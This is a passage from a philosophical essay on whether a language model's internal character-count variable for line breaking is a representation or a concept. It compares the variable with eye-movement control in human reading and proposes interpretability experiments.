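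Gurnee and colleagues did the reverse when they replaced the true count with false ones. Their best evidence of a natural error is the @@ illusion, in which the model's comparisons of two lines fit a count that starts in the wrong place. A simple loss of information wouldn't explain this. It should be easy to try a correction like Harding's by leaving the @@ in the text, restoring the true count in the activations and checking whether the line break comes back.

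Harding requires that a representation be able to misrepresent, because representations should help explain a system's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, so a test for representation can leave misrepresentation out. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which asks when a model's internal states count as beliefs, also finds the condition redundant for its purposes. The condition is worth keeping for bookkeeping variables because a system's mistakes are often the best clue to what its states stand for.

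The bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues found in a sparse transformer meets the first two conditions on their test lists, since its signal separates flat lists from nested ones and freezing the circuit severely damaged the model's performance. But the model often closes too few brackets on long nested lists. If the signal stands for nesting depth, it misrepresents these lists as flat. If it stands for the density of opening brackets, it is accurate, and the model fails because density is a poor guide to how many brackets to close. An experimenter can't use Harding's test to choose between these descriptions, because the test requires deciding in advance which property to correct.

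### Ramsey's objection to detectors

The philosopher William Ramsey thinks that researchers use the word "representation" far too freely. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the first chapter of his book *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he argues that representations helped explain thinking in older theories, which treated it as the manipulation of symbols. He argues that researchers then applied the word to neural networks, where it often means little more than an internal state that has effects. Ramsey compares this to what happened in astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, a solid sphere explained why the stars kept their places relative to each other as they circled the Earth. Copernicus and others kept the spheres even though his system, in which the Earth turned instead, no longer required anything to hold the stars in place.

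Ramsey's *job description challenge* is to explain what a state does that makes it function as a representation. Ward (2026) notes that Ramsey separates this from questions about states we already assume to be representations.

Ramsey's main target among newer theories is the *receptor notion*, the idea that a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. According to Akagi's *Representation Re-construed*, Ramsey thinks this notion lies behind the claim that certain cells in a frog's brain represent flies, and similar claims about the Venus flytrap. In a later chapter, *The receptor notion and its problems*, Ramsey argues that such detectors don't meet his challenge. His alternative, as Sprevak describes it, is to call these states causal relays and carry on with the science much as before. A flytrap closes when an insect touches its hairs, and saying that the plant represented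 the insect adds little to that explanation.

The bracket circuit looks like a relay in this sense. Its detector, averaging step and threshold explain both its successes and its failure on long lists. Adding that the signal represents depth makes the explanation worse, because we would then expect the circuit to handle long lists correctly.

The line count is a stronger candidate for a representation. Each of its ten features alone detects a range of counts, but together they lie along a curve in the order of the counts, and the network uses this order. Artiga (2026) discusses the view that *structural representations* differ from detectors because a system performs a task by using a correspondence between their structure and the structure of something else. Ramsey accepts a version of this idea and thinks it was reasonable for the older theories to include internal states that represent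 in the way a map does.

The boundary heads are the part of the network that uses the structure, since they rotate the whole curve at once. This wouldn't work if the counts lay along a straight line because, as Gurnee and colleagues explain, comparing a count with a width would then amount to multiplying the two numbers. A line of 42 characters at a width of 50 would score the same as a line of 30 characters at a width of 70 (2,100 in both cases), although the first has 8 characters left and the second has 40. Describing the states as counts explains why the mechanism responds at about the same distance from the margin whatever the width. This would seem a coincidence if we described the mechanism as a huge set of relays, one for each pair of count and width. Because the count description explains this pattern, it seems to meet Ramsey's demand.

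The curve matches the structure of the numbers only locally. Neighbouring counts have similar vectors, but as counts get further apart, the similarity becomes negative and then positive again. The boundary heads still work because attention strongly favours the best match.

Some of Ramsey's critics think he is too strict about when detectors count as representations. Akagi would accept them as representations in systems that we construe as organisms. This doesn't help much with Claude, because whether to regard it as anything like an organism is about as controversial as whether it has concepts. Morgan worries instead that even structural representations are too common to be distinctively mental, since plants have them too. If he is right, the line count could be a representation without being part of a mind.

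### What the count stands for

It is hard to tell what any internal state stands for from its causes alone. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) gives the example of a state that normally responds to dogs but also responds to a horse in poor light. The response to the horse could be an error, if the state represents dogs, or it could be correct, if the state represents "dog, or horse in poor light".

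A common solution is that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. In animals, evolution can give states this function. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that learning from feedback can too, which makes the idea applicable to trained networks.

The @@ illusion raises the same problem for the line count, because one could say that the count stands for the number of characters since the last line break *or @@*, and that the illusion therefore involves no error. The count's function makes it more plausible that it stands for the number of characters since the last line break alone. Training presumably preserved the count because it helped the model predict line breaks, and in prose it helps only if it starts at the previous line break.

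#### Exact or approximate length

The state might represent an exact number of characters or only an approximate length. The probes are typically off by about five characters, and the features cover wider ranges as the count grows, much like the sense of number in animals. Both findings favour an approximate length. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) explains that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is true only if the state guarantees it, given suitable background conditions. A state that occurs on lines of 40, 42 and 45 characters doesn't guarantee any one of these lengths, so by this definition it can't carry the information that a line has exactly 42 characters. Other definitions require only that the state make something more likely, which allows it to carry information about an exact count.

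Whether the state stands for an exact count or a range affects what counts as an error. Suppose a line has 42 characters so far, but the model is in the state typical of 47. The line width is 50 and the next word needs five characters, so the word fits, but the model is likely to break the line too early. If the state stands for exactly 47 characters, it misrepresents the line, but if it stands for 47 give or take five, it is accurate and its content doesn't explain the mistake.

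This favours the exact reading, since a single character can decide whether a word fits. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the representation becomes more sharply peaked over the first few layers, so the network keeps reducing the error. The variable may be a character count with limited precision, just as a kitchen scale accurate to within five grams still measures weight in grams, though the evidence doesn't prove this.

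#### Length or nearness to the limit

It would matter more if the state represented only how close the line is to its limit. Some features do depend on line width. Gurnee and colleagues describe three features that are active between roughly 20 and 45 characters. One is active at every line width, another mainly in wide text, and the third mainly when the line is almost full. Someone who looked at text of only one width could easily mistake the third for a length feature.

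The boundary heads compare the count with the line width, which is good evidence that the count as a whole doesn't stand for nearness to the limit. If it did, the comparison would be unnecessary.

The test data separate the character count from the number of characters remaining less well for long lines. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped their prose at widths from 15 to 150 in steps of five, so a line of 20 characters could have anything from 0 to 130 characters remaining. But a line of 140 characters occurs only at widths of 140, 145 and 150, so it never has more than ten remaining. At the top of the range, a feature for a high count would look nearly the same as one for an almost full line. The main substitution experiment avoids this problem because its line had 42 characters, a count that occurs at most of the widths. T-Tech's results for open models have this problem at every count because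 all of the text had the same width.

A more direct test would take two texts that both stop after 42 characters, one with a line width of 50 and the other 100, and copy the early count state from the narrow text into the wide one. If the state stands for length, little should change. If it stands for nearness to the limit, the model should break the line far too early.

#### The observer's label

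Researchers have to name the quantities they look for, and they can easily mistake their own label for what the state represents. Gurnee and colleagues had a related problem early in their project, when they trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a combination of the current token's position and the line width. They made little progress. They didn't yet know that the model keeps the line width separate from the character count, or that it represents the width only at line breaks. They found the right quantities through the sparse dictionary's features, which they hadn't chosen in advance. These findings are also modest evidence that the early count doesn't represent nearness to the limit, since nearness depends on both position and width.

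Using a dictionary of features doesn't entirely remove the risk of mistaking one variable for another that is correlated with it. Gurnee and colleagues chose their ten features by averaging each feature's activity at every character count and keeping those that varied strongly and smoothly. Selecting by any other quantity that rises and falls with the character count would have given much the same features. The printed width of the line is one example, since it is proportional to the number of characters when they are all equally wide. Testing the features on text that mixes Latin letters with Chinese characters, which take up two columns in many terminals, could show whether they track character count or width.

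The label matters because calling the variable "line length" suggests that it matches a human concept. People can apply that concept to a line in the middle of a page or one with no margin, and they can judge two lines equally long even if only one is full. A state that stood only for "nearly time to break" couldn't be used in these ways. It would be the same for 42 characters at a width of 50 as for 92 at a width of 100, because both leave eight characters. For the early count in Claude, the best-supported description is "characters on this line so far, to within several characters". "Nearness to the limit" fits the later features for characters remaining, which are also closer to what someone writing a birthday card pays attention to.

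## Accounts of concepts that exclude bookkeeping variables

Someone can accept that the line count in Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters so far in a line and still deny that it is a concept. Several philosophers and cognitive scientists have proposed conditions that a state must meet to belong to a system's thinking and not only to the mechanisms that support it. They weren't writing about line lengths, so applying their conditions to the count takes some work.

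### Is the count an implementation detail?

The count is not an implementation detail in the best-known sense of "implementation", which comes from the neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982). Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations it uses and the steps it takes, and the implementation level covers the hardware that carries out those steps.

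The computational description of line breaking is that a line should end when the next word would cross the margin. The algorithm estimates the number of characters so far on the line and the line width, works out the remaining space, and compares it with the length of the next word. The character count is part of this algorithm, but it can be implemented in quite different ways. An LSTM from 2015 kept it in one slowly decaying cell, while Claude represents it along a curve.

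The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, makes a similar distinction using a calculator. Faint printing has an electrical or mechanical explanation, but explaining why the calculator takes longer to compute a sine than a sum requires describing its method. Explaining why an inserted @@ makes Claude misjudge a line also requires describing Claude's method, including the count.

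This doesn't help the opposing view much. Marr's own theory includes many representations at the algorithmic level, such as those of edges and sudden changes in brightness, but few people would say that everyone who can see has concepts of these.

### Pylyshyn's functional architecture

Pylyshyn's *Computation and cognition* (1980) instead distinguishes the fixed capacities of a mind, which he calls its *functional architecture*, from the representations and algorithms it uses on particular occasions. A function belongs to the architecture only if it is *cognitively impenetrable*, meaning that such things as goals, beliefs and inferences can't influence it. In *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?*, Pylyshyn argues that a significant part of visual perception is impenetrable. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines with different arrowheads look unequal even to someone who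 has just measured them.

The count changes with every token, so it can't be a fixed capacity, but the operation that produces it might be. One could test this by checking whether anything a user tells the model changes how it counts. An instruction not to wrap the text would be a poor test, because the model could keep counting without using the result.

The @@ illusion is more informative. Some of the counting heads moved part of their attention to the @@, even though nothing in a passage about metals suggests a git diff. They seem to respond to the delimiter largely regardless of the kind of text around it.

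The transformer's structure gives another reason to expect this. Heads in the first layer can read only the tokens' starting vectors, and heads in the second layer can read only those vectors and what the first layer added. Suppose a user writes, "Treat @@ as ordinary text and count it as part of the line." The model probably needs many layers to understand this sentence, but the first two layers already produce a good estimate of the count. Later layers can't send anything back to the first two unless the model writes it out as text, so instructions that take many layers to understand probably can't affect the early count.

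However, the same argument applies to everything else the first two layers compute, including the early steps in recognising the word "aluminum", and nobody would conclude that the model can't have a concept of aluminum. Pylyshyn's test identifies an early process, but the quantity that process computes could appear again in later layers, in a form that instructions do affect.

Impenetrability is also easy to confuse with *informational encapsulation*, a stricter property that limits the information a process can draw on from anywhere else in the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*, encapsulation entails impenetrability, but the reverse doesn't hold. The counting heads could respond to many kinds of delimiter, and so be only loosely encapsulated, even if nothing like a belief could affect them.

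### Personal and subpersonal explanation

Another way to exclude the count is to call it subpersonal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the distinction between personal and subpersonal explanation in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), with pain as his main example. A personal explanation of why someone pulls a hand off a hot stove is that it hurt. A subpersonal explanation describes the nerve signals and the brain regions that process them. It doesn't add anything about the pain, because nerves and brain regions aren't in pain. Elsewhere, Dennett equates what he is conscious of with what he has access to, and says that much else happens in him.

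There are likewise two ways to explain why Claude ended the line after "also called". One is the kind of reason a typist might give, that the next word wouldn't fit. The other is a subpersonal explanation, that the boundary heads matched the character count to the line width and later layers compared the remaining space with the length of "aluminum". Only the second needs to mention the count, which fits the machinery view.

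Dennett, however, drew the distinction between personal and subpersonal levels for people, and it isn't clear that a language model has a personal level. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes accounts on which only a whole subject can reason. Paul Boghossian, for example, requires that a reasoner take the premises to justify the conclusion. If language models have no beliefs or other attitudes, some of these accounts immediately imply that they can't reason. But then all of a model's states are subpersonal, including the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge as well as the line count, so the distinction gives no reason to exclude bookkeeping variables in particular.

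Advocates of the machinery view therefore need a boundary within the model. Block's notion of *access-consciousness*, which he distinguishes from experience in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), could supply one. A state is access-conscious when it is available for use in reasoning and for rationally guiding speech and action. Researchers can investigate whether the line count is available in this way without deciding whether Claude is a person or has experiences.

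### Stich's subdoxastic states

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes in more detail where such a boundary might lie. A *subdoxastic state* is a psychological state that helps to cause beliefs without being a belief. In one of his examples, Béla Julesz showed each eye the same pattern of random dots, but with one section shifted sideways in one eye's copy. This section seemed to float in front of the rest or behind it. The visual system has to measure the shift to produce this impression. The viewer comes to believe that some dots are nearer but can't say why, and has no belief about the shift.

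Stich identifies two features of beliefs that subdoxastic states lack. People normally have *access* to their beliefs, meaning that they can become aware of them and report them. Beliefs are also *inferentially integrated*, meaning that almost any belief can contribute to an inference to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Subdoxastic states can lead to only a narrow range of beliefs.

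Stich imagines an ordinary speaker whose language system stores some grammatical rule, and who believes that if this rule holds, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. A linguist who *believed* the rule would probably infer that Chomsky is mistaken, but the ordinary speaker won't, because the stored rule doesn't combine with the speaker's beliefs.

Suppose, similarly, that a user tells Claude that any line over 40 characters disqualifies a poem from a competition, and the current line has reached 42. If the model's character count is like a belief, it should help the model conclude that the poem is disqualified. A subdoxastic count would affect where the line breaks without contributing to that conclusion, although the model might still reach it in some other way.

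Stich's paper is about beliefs and doesn't offer a theory of concepts, but philosophers commonly treat concepts as the components of beliefs. If the count is never a component of anything like a belief, there is little reason to call it a concept in a strict sense.

#### Objections to Stich

Gilbert Harman held that perception involves inference all the way down to the stimulation of the retina. He also held that whatever a perceiver uses as a premise is something like a belief, so he was willing to count retinal stimulations as beliefs. By similar reasoning, the line count would be a belief because the model uses it to work out how much room is left. Stich agrees that inference may reach that far down, but he would rather give up the principle that only beliefs can take part in inference. This seems the better choice, because if we called all these states beliefs, we would need a new word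 for the ones that people can report and use freely.

An experiment by E. H. Hess is a harder case for Stich, and the one most like the line count. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but couldn't say why. Some might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them. Stich thinks such a question would prompt them to start forming a new belief, perhaps with the help of the subdoxastic state, whereas a question about your mother's maiden name brings out a belief you already had.

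Reports of line length are ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic's 2026 paper on the J-space found that the line count is normally absent from the J-space but appears there when a question requires it. The question may give the model access to the existing count, or it may lead the model to form a separate state.

Access and integration could also occur separately. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a blog post about his 2019 book, the philosopher Declan Smithies imagines someone who is disposed to judge that a grammatical rule is true and believes that, if it is, Chomsky is mistaken, but isn't disposed to draw the conclusion. This seems irrational, which Smithies takes to show that the person does believe the rule. In his opposite case, the person is disposed to draw the conclusion but not to judge that the rule is true. That seems irrational too, so he denies that the stored rule is a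 belief. For Smithies, whether a state is a belief depends on access to conscious experience.

This is hard to apply to Claude, because nobody knows how to test whether it has experiences. Block's notion of access is easier to test. But using it makes Stich's two features much less independent, because Block's definition of access includes availability for reasoning.

Another reply, *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, argues that verbal states are less sophisticated than philosophers suppose, that non-verbal states are more sophisticated, and that both only partly meet standards such as Stich's. If so, we shouldn't expect the count to be completely isolated or completely free. It would be more useful to compare the range of conclusions the count can affect with the range an uncontroversial concept can affect.

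### What isolation would look like in a transformer

Stich places subdoxastic states in separate, special-purpose subsystems. A transformer's architecture does not separate subsystems in this way, because every layer reads from the same residual stream, so any isolation has to come from the weights.

An attention head or MLP starts by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix of weights, W. Leaving out the rescaling step, we can write the residual stream as r + μ(c), where μ(c) is the part that depends on the count c and r is everything else. The component then receives

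W(r + μ(c)) = Wr + Wμ(c)

If Wμ(c) is nearly the same for every c, the component can't distinguish between counts. The count would be isolated if this were true of almost every component not involved in line breaking, and if the line-breaking components didn't pass the count on to the others in a different form.

Gurnee and colleagues found that deleting the count did little harm except to the prediction of line breaks. This is weaker evidence that the count is isolated than it looks, because Stich's test concerns the inferences a state *could* contribute to, and ordinary text rarely calls for any inference from the length of a line. Similarly, forgetting their mother's maiden name would hardly affect what someone wrote from day to day. The @@ illusion is evidence that the count isn't isolated, because it also affected the model's explicit comparisons of two lines.

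Isolation can also apply to a state's inputs. Stich notes that a person could acquire a belief about the dots on their retina in many ways, such as hearing it from someone they trust or reading an instrument. Probably no belief could produce the subdoxastic state that represents the same fact. In Claude, the early count depends on token lengths and on where the counting heads start. If a user says a line is 46 characters long without showing it, there is no obvious way for that statement to put the early layers into the state for 46.

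### The Generality Constraint

Gareth Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), proposed a condition that bears on concepts directly. According to his *Generality Constraint*, whoever can think that *a* is F can also think that *a* is G, for any other property G they can think of, and that *b* is F, for any other object *b* they can think of. The reason is that a thought exercises separate abilities. Thinking that this line is 46 characters long requires an ability to think of the line and an ability to think of something as 46 characters long. Both should be available for other thoughts:

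| | 46 characters long | in French |
|---|---|---|
| This line | This line is 46 characters long | This line is in French |
| The title | The title is 46 characters long | The title is in French |
| The password | The password is 46 characters long | The password is in French |

Claude can write all six sentences. That is some evidence that it has a concept of length in characters, but not that the line count is this concept. To be this concept, the count would have to contribute to Claude's judgements about the length of titles and passwords as well as lines.

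As far as the line-breaking experiments show, the count has no separate part that represents its subject. It is always about the current token's line, much as a fuel gauge is always about the tank it is connected to. Even the directions for the length of a finished line match those for the current count poorly, so the state for "46 so far" is quite unlike the state for "that line had 46".

Someone who counts these variables as concepts could reply that the two curves have the same structure and that the boundary heads rotate one onto the other almost perfectly, so the model might be using one system of lengths for two subjects. The reply is reasonable, but two closely related subjects used for the same task fall well short of Evans's condition.

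A model could in principle use the line's character count to work out the length of a password. Suppose a line has 20 characters of prose followed by a 46-character password. The count is 20 just before the password and 66 at its end, so the model could subtract to get 46. But the probes on Claude have a typical error of about five characters. If the model's two counts had independent errors of that size, the typical error in the difference would be about √(5² + 5²), or 7 characters. A model that relied only on this method would be noticeably bad at judging password length.

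The transformer architecture does not rule out this kind of recombination. Millière and Buckner describe research that found "binding ID" vectors in language models, which mark which attribute belongs to which entity. They also report that standard transformers do very well on artificial tests that put known words into familiar structures, but much worse when the structures are new, though flaws in the tests may account for some of the failures. The constraint can therefore be used to test which of a model's states count as concepts, since only some of them might meet it.

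#### Camp's weaker condition

Critics often object that Evans's constraint would deny concepts to animals and infants. An infant may be able to think about several objects and properties without being able to combine all of them. Elisabeth Camp, in *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), proposes a weaker condition. A thinker must be able to entertain *many* of the thoughts that recombining its abilities would produce, without being directly confronted with what those thoughts are about. Camp argues that creatures without language can meet this condition.

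The objection is a good one, but it makes a stronger case for animal concepts than for treating the line count as a concept. An animal that can think of several companions as near, far, friendly or dangerous already recombines its concepts a good deal. The model would still need to apply the count to more than a couple of subjects, and to lines that aren't there, for instance by judging how long a line would be with another word in it. A planner that tries out different wordings before writing could use this ability, but the evidence from line breaking doesn't show that the count provides it.

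### Tacit knowledge as a middle status

These conditions leave a large gap between a mere cause of behaviour and a concept. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, fills part of it with *tacit knowledge*, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Tacit knowledge of a rule is more than behaviour that conforms to the rule and less than an explicit statement of the rule that the system looks up. Davies requires three things:

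- *Semantic description*: the system's inputs and outputs represent something.
- *Causal systematicity*: when several inputs and outputs share a pattern, a single internal mechanism, a *causal common factor*, is responsible for all of them.
- *Syntactic structure*: the representations of these inputs share some property that engages this mechanism.

Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations would fail the last condition. They represent "coffee" differently in different contexts, so their representations of "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" may share no exact property. Budding proposes a weaker version of the condition for language models, which requires only that similar inputs have representations that lie close together.

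Budding's evidence concerns factual knowledge rather than counting. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) edited the weights of the language model GPT-J to change single facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The model then usually gave the new answer to rephrased questions too, while most unrelated answers stayed the same, as expected if a common factor produced all the answers about one fact. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, the edit would have changed only one answer. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to generalise or affected other facts, and later research found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so it is less certain where the common factor is.

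The line count fits Davies's conditions well. Lines with no word in common but the same number of characters put the network in nearly the same state, and the same heads then use that state to help decide where to break. The count fits Budding's weaker condition less exactly, because she relies on the embedding layer to bring similar inputs together. Two lines of 42 characters needn't start with similar vectors, and they become similar only after the counting heads have processed them.

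Davies's account also helps with an objection that Quine raised against Chomsky's use of tacit knowledge. If different rules produce the same behaviour, how can we know which one a speaker follows? For a count c, a line width k and a next word of length w, the model could break the line when

c + w > k

or when

w > k − c

These rules always give the same result, so observing line breaks could not show which one describes what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues found a state for k − c, the number of characters remaining, and changed the model's decision by replacing it. Their result favours w > k − c.

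On this account, Claude has tacit knowledge of a *rule* for breaking lines, and the count is one of the states through which it applies the rule. This description is more informative than "machinery", but it doesn't make the count a concept. As Budding notes, a speaker can have tacit knowledge of a grammatical rule without having the concepts needed to state it, and tacit knowledge typically works only in particular circumstances, whereas beliefs have many uses. She also leaves open whether "knowledge" is the right word, and someone who finds it too generous can still accept the account's claim about causes.

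### What the tests predict

Davies's conditions predict that replacing the count will change line breaks in the same way across unrelated texts. Both sides can accept this prediction, but they disagree about what else will change. The other accounts suggest experiments to test this.

| Test | Experiment | Favours the machinery view | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impenetrability (Pylyshyn) | Tell the model to treat the @@ as an ordinary part of the line | The count still partly restarts at the @@ | The model counts from the line break |
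| Access (Dennett, Block, Stich) | Ask how long the current line is, and replace the count | The answer stays the same | The answer follows the new count |
| Inference from the count (Stich) | Give the rule about the poetry competition, and replace the count | Only the line breaks change | The verdict on the poem changes too |
| Inference to the count (Stich) | Mention the length of a line without showing it | The count's curve shows no trace of this length | The state for this length appears |
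| Generality (Evans) | Ask for the length of a title or password, and replace the count at its end | The answer stays the same | The answer shifts by the same amount |
| Weaker generality (Camp) | Ask how long the line would be with another word in it, and replace the count | The answer stays the same | The answer shifts by the same amount |

The experiments on access face the problem raised by Hess's photographs. If the answer follows the new count, the model may be reporting the count itself or a separate state formed from it. In the second case, Stich would call the original count subdoxastic. The poetry competition experiment has the same weakness. It would help to trace which components read the count directly and check whether a new state for the length appears in later layers.

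An unchanged answer can also have more than one explanation. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, point out that a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, just as it can pass without having that ability. Claude's answer might stay the same after the count is replaced because Claude can also add up the lengths of the words on the line. Researchers could check for this by running the same experiment on a quantity that the model clearly can report, such as a number stated earlier in the text.

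## How far the comparison with eye movements in reading holds

Much of the machinery view's appeal comes from an analogy with reading. As you read a line, your visual system uses the lengths and positions of the words ahead to work out where your eyes should stop next, but you aren't aware of the values it computes. Nobody would list "intended length of the next eye movement" among a reader's concepts, and on the machinery view it would be just as odd to list the line count among Claude's.

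Research on reading largely supports this argument's claims about people. It is less clear whether the line count is similar enough to the quantities that control eye movements for the same conclusion to apply to it.

### How the eyes move along a line

A reader's eyes move along a line in jumps, called *saccades*, separated by brief stops, called *fixations*. *Neurophysiological constraints on the eye-mind link* (Reichle and Reingold, 2013) reports that most fixations last 200 to 250 milliseconds, though some are as short as 50 or as long as 800. Readers have to look directly at most words because only about the central two degrees of the eye's field of view are sharp enough to identify the features of print.

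Vision further from the point of gaze is blurred but still shows the spaces between words. The visual system uses these spaces to guide where the eyes land next, so it estimates a word's length and position before the reader identifies the word. The eyes aim for the middle of the word, where recognition is fastest, but usually land slightly left of the middle.

From recordings of brain activity, Reichle and Reingold estimate that the brain is well into recognising a word about 148 ms after the eyes land on it. In a 240 ms fixation, that leaves only 92 ms to prepare a saccade, which takes at least 125 ms. They propose that readers make up the time by starting to recognise each word while still looking at the one before. They cite evidence that a word's frequency starts to affect fixation times more than 110 ms earlier with such a preview than without it.

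*E-Z Reader*, a computational model of eye movements, gives one account of how recognition and eye movements fit together. Reichle, Pollatsek and Rayner (2012), in *Using E-Z Reader to Simulate Eye Movements in Nonreading Tasks*, divide recognition into a quick *familiarity check*, which predicts that the reader is about to recognise the word, and *lexical access*, which retrieves its meaning. With their revised parameters, the average times in milliseconds are

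familiarity check = 1.15^d × (104 − 3.5 ln(frequency) − 39 × predictability)

lexical access = 0.34 × (104 − 3.5 ln(frequency) − 39 × predictability)

Frequency is the number of times the word occurs per million words. Predictability is the proportion of people who can guess the word from what comes before it. The variable d is the average distance, in characters, from the point of fixation to the word's letters. The simulated reader guesses the word with a probability equal to its predictability, and when it does, the familiarity check takes no time.

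Take a five-letter word that occurs 100 times per million and that nobody could have guessed. The expression in brackets comes to 88, and if the eyes are on the middle letter, d is 1.2. Without any preview, the average sequence is:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | Recognition of the word begins |
| 104 ms | The familiarity check ends, and preparation of a saccade to the next word begins |
| 134 ms | Lexical access ends, and attention begins to shift |
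| 159 ms | Attention reaches the next word, and its recognition begins |
| 229 ms | It becomes too late to cancel the saccade |
| 254 ms | The eyes start to move |
| 279 ms | The eyes land |

The reader therefore previews the next word for 95 ms. If the familiarity check on that word finishes before 229 ms, a saccade to the following word replaces the planned one, and the eyes skip the previewed word.

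Saccades are also inaccurate. In E-Z Reader, those meant to cover more than seven characters tend to fall short, and shorter ones tend to go too far. After a fixation of 240 ms, a saccade aimed ten characters ahead lands about half a character short on average, with a standard deviation of two characters. The chance of an automatic correction rises by 16 percentage points for each character between the landing place and the middle of the word.

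The *preferred saccade length* is the distance at which saccades neither overshoot nor undershoot, and it depends on what someone has been reading. *Reading sentences of uniform word length* (Cutter, Drieghe and Liversedge, 2018) describes earlier work in which this length became shorter when people read 30 consecutive sentences made entirely of three-letter words. Claude's estimate of the line width similarly depends on recent text. Gurnee and colleagues found that by the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width they tried.

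E-Z Reader's main rival, *SWIFT*, triggers saccades differently. A timer starts them at random intervals, a difficult word can delay the timer, and the reader processes several words at once. Both models explain why people look longer at rare words. *Predictive modeling of parafoveal information processing during reading* notes that many comparisons between models of this kind have been only qualitative. It matters for the analogy that researchers have to compare models because readers cannot tell what makes their eyes move.

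### Return sweeps

The closest counterpart to a line-length state is whatever controls the *return sweep*, the long saccade from the end of one line to the start of the next. The eyes travel back over nearly the whole line, a distance that roughly corresponds to the number of characters since the last line break.

Adedeji, Vasilev and colleagues (2021), in *Return-sweep saccades in oral reading*, recorded 13,738 return sweeps from 40 students. The students read passages of about eleven lines, averaging 64 characters per line, some silently and some aloud.

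| Average | Silent | Aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Forward saccade within a line | 8.7 characters | 7.0 characters |
| Return sweep | 55.1 characters | 57.7 characters |
| Start of sweep, from end of line | 5.2 characters | 3.7 characters |
| Landing, from start of next line | 6.6 characters | 5.7 characters |
| Sweeps followed by a leftward correction | 64% | 71% |
| Fixation within a line | 231 ms | 263 ms |
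| Fixation before a correction | 150 ms | 152 ms |

*Return sweeps in reading* notes that saccades generally fall about 10% short of their target. For a return sweep of 55 characters, that would be five or six characters. The error is almost always in the same direction. In Slattery and Vasilev (2019), *An eye-movement exploration into return-sweep targeting during reading*, 57% of return sweeps needed a correction to the left, while fewer than 1% landed to the left of the line. The error grows with line length. *Spelling ability influences early letter encoding during reading* reports corrections after 63% of sweeps on short lines and 83% on long ones, with the eyes landing 5.4 and 8.0 characters into the new line, respectively.

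The correction seems to be largely automatic. Reading aloud lengthened other fixations but had almost no effect on the brief one before a correction. *Are the differences between intra-line and return-sweep fixation durations driven by linguistic…* (Parker, Tao and Vasilev, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Hofmeister, in which this fixation lasted just as long when people scanned meaningless strings of letters. Readers do take in some information during it, however, because they spend less time on the line's first word afterwards.

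Claude's count is typically off by about five characters, so it is about as accurate as readers' eye movements on lines of this length. But readers can correct a bad landing after about 150 ms, whereas Claude can't change a line break once it has written it.

Readers may not need a record of line length, because they can see the left margin, even if it is blurred, and it could guide their eyes back. Slattery and Vasilev asked 32 people to read two stories, one of which had the first word of every line in bold. The bold type made return sweeps land about half a character closer to the margin, and the share that needed correction fell from 60.5% to 55.6%. The length of the first word made no overall difference, so readers seem to aim for a place near the margin rather than the middle of a word, which is where they aim within a line. Claude has no margin to look at and has to compute the line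 length from its tokens.

E-Z Reader and SWIFT did not originally cover return sweeps, because their developers worked with single lines of text. Slattery and Vasilev think the models may need a separate mechanism for targeting these sweeps. The part of eye control most like the line count is therefore one of the less understood parts.

### What people know about their own eye movements

Several experiments have tested whether people know what their eyes are doing, though in tasks other than reading. Mahon, Clarke and Hunt (2018), in *The role of attention in eye-movement awareness*, used people's tendency to look at an object that suddenly appears on a screen, even if it is irrelevant to their task. Participants reported only about a quarter of these mistaken eye movements. They were more likely to notice one if their eyes had stayed longer on the object. A measure of how much attention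 they had paid to the object was not associated with noticing, so inattention doesn't seem to explain the ones they missed.

*In pursuit of saccade awareness* (2026) studied people following a moving target with their eyes, which make occasional saccades to catch up with it. Participants had some voluntary control over these saccades, but their awareness of them was low in every experiment. A person can therefore influence a process without being able to report it. The same could be true of a language model, so if an instruction changed how Claude counts, that wouldn't show that Claude can report the count.

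Earlier results summarised in the same paper mostly point the same way. People confuse their own past fixations with someone else's, and even remember fixations they never made. Their awareness stays low even with live feedback about where they are looking. But some studies suggest that people can estimate how long they took to start a saccade. The paper's researchers had also previously found some awareness of *microsaccades*, which are much smaller than ordinary saccades, though no evidence that people feel they are making these movements themselves.

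Reports also depend on what people are looking for. Gregori Grgič, Crespi and de'Sperati (2016), in *Assessing Self-Awareness through Gaze Agency*, showed people bouncing balls and asked them to find out what caused a series of beeps. Sometimes the cause was their own saccades. People were more inclined to name their eyes as the cause if the experimenters had first drawn attention to their eyes, or had let them experience beeps that depended on where they looked. A greater inclination doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, and the researchers measure the two separately.

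These experiments mostly test whether people are aware of the eye movement itself. In the analogy, the line count corresponds to quantities like the intended length of a saccade. Knowing that your eyes went to the wrong place is much easier than knowing that the saccade was meant to be nine characters long, and even the more favourable results give little reason to think that people can report such quantities.

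### What the line count shares with eye control

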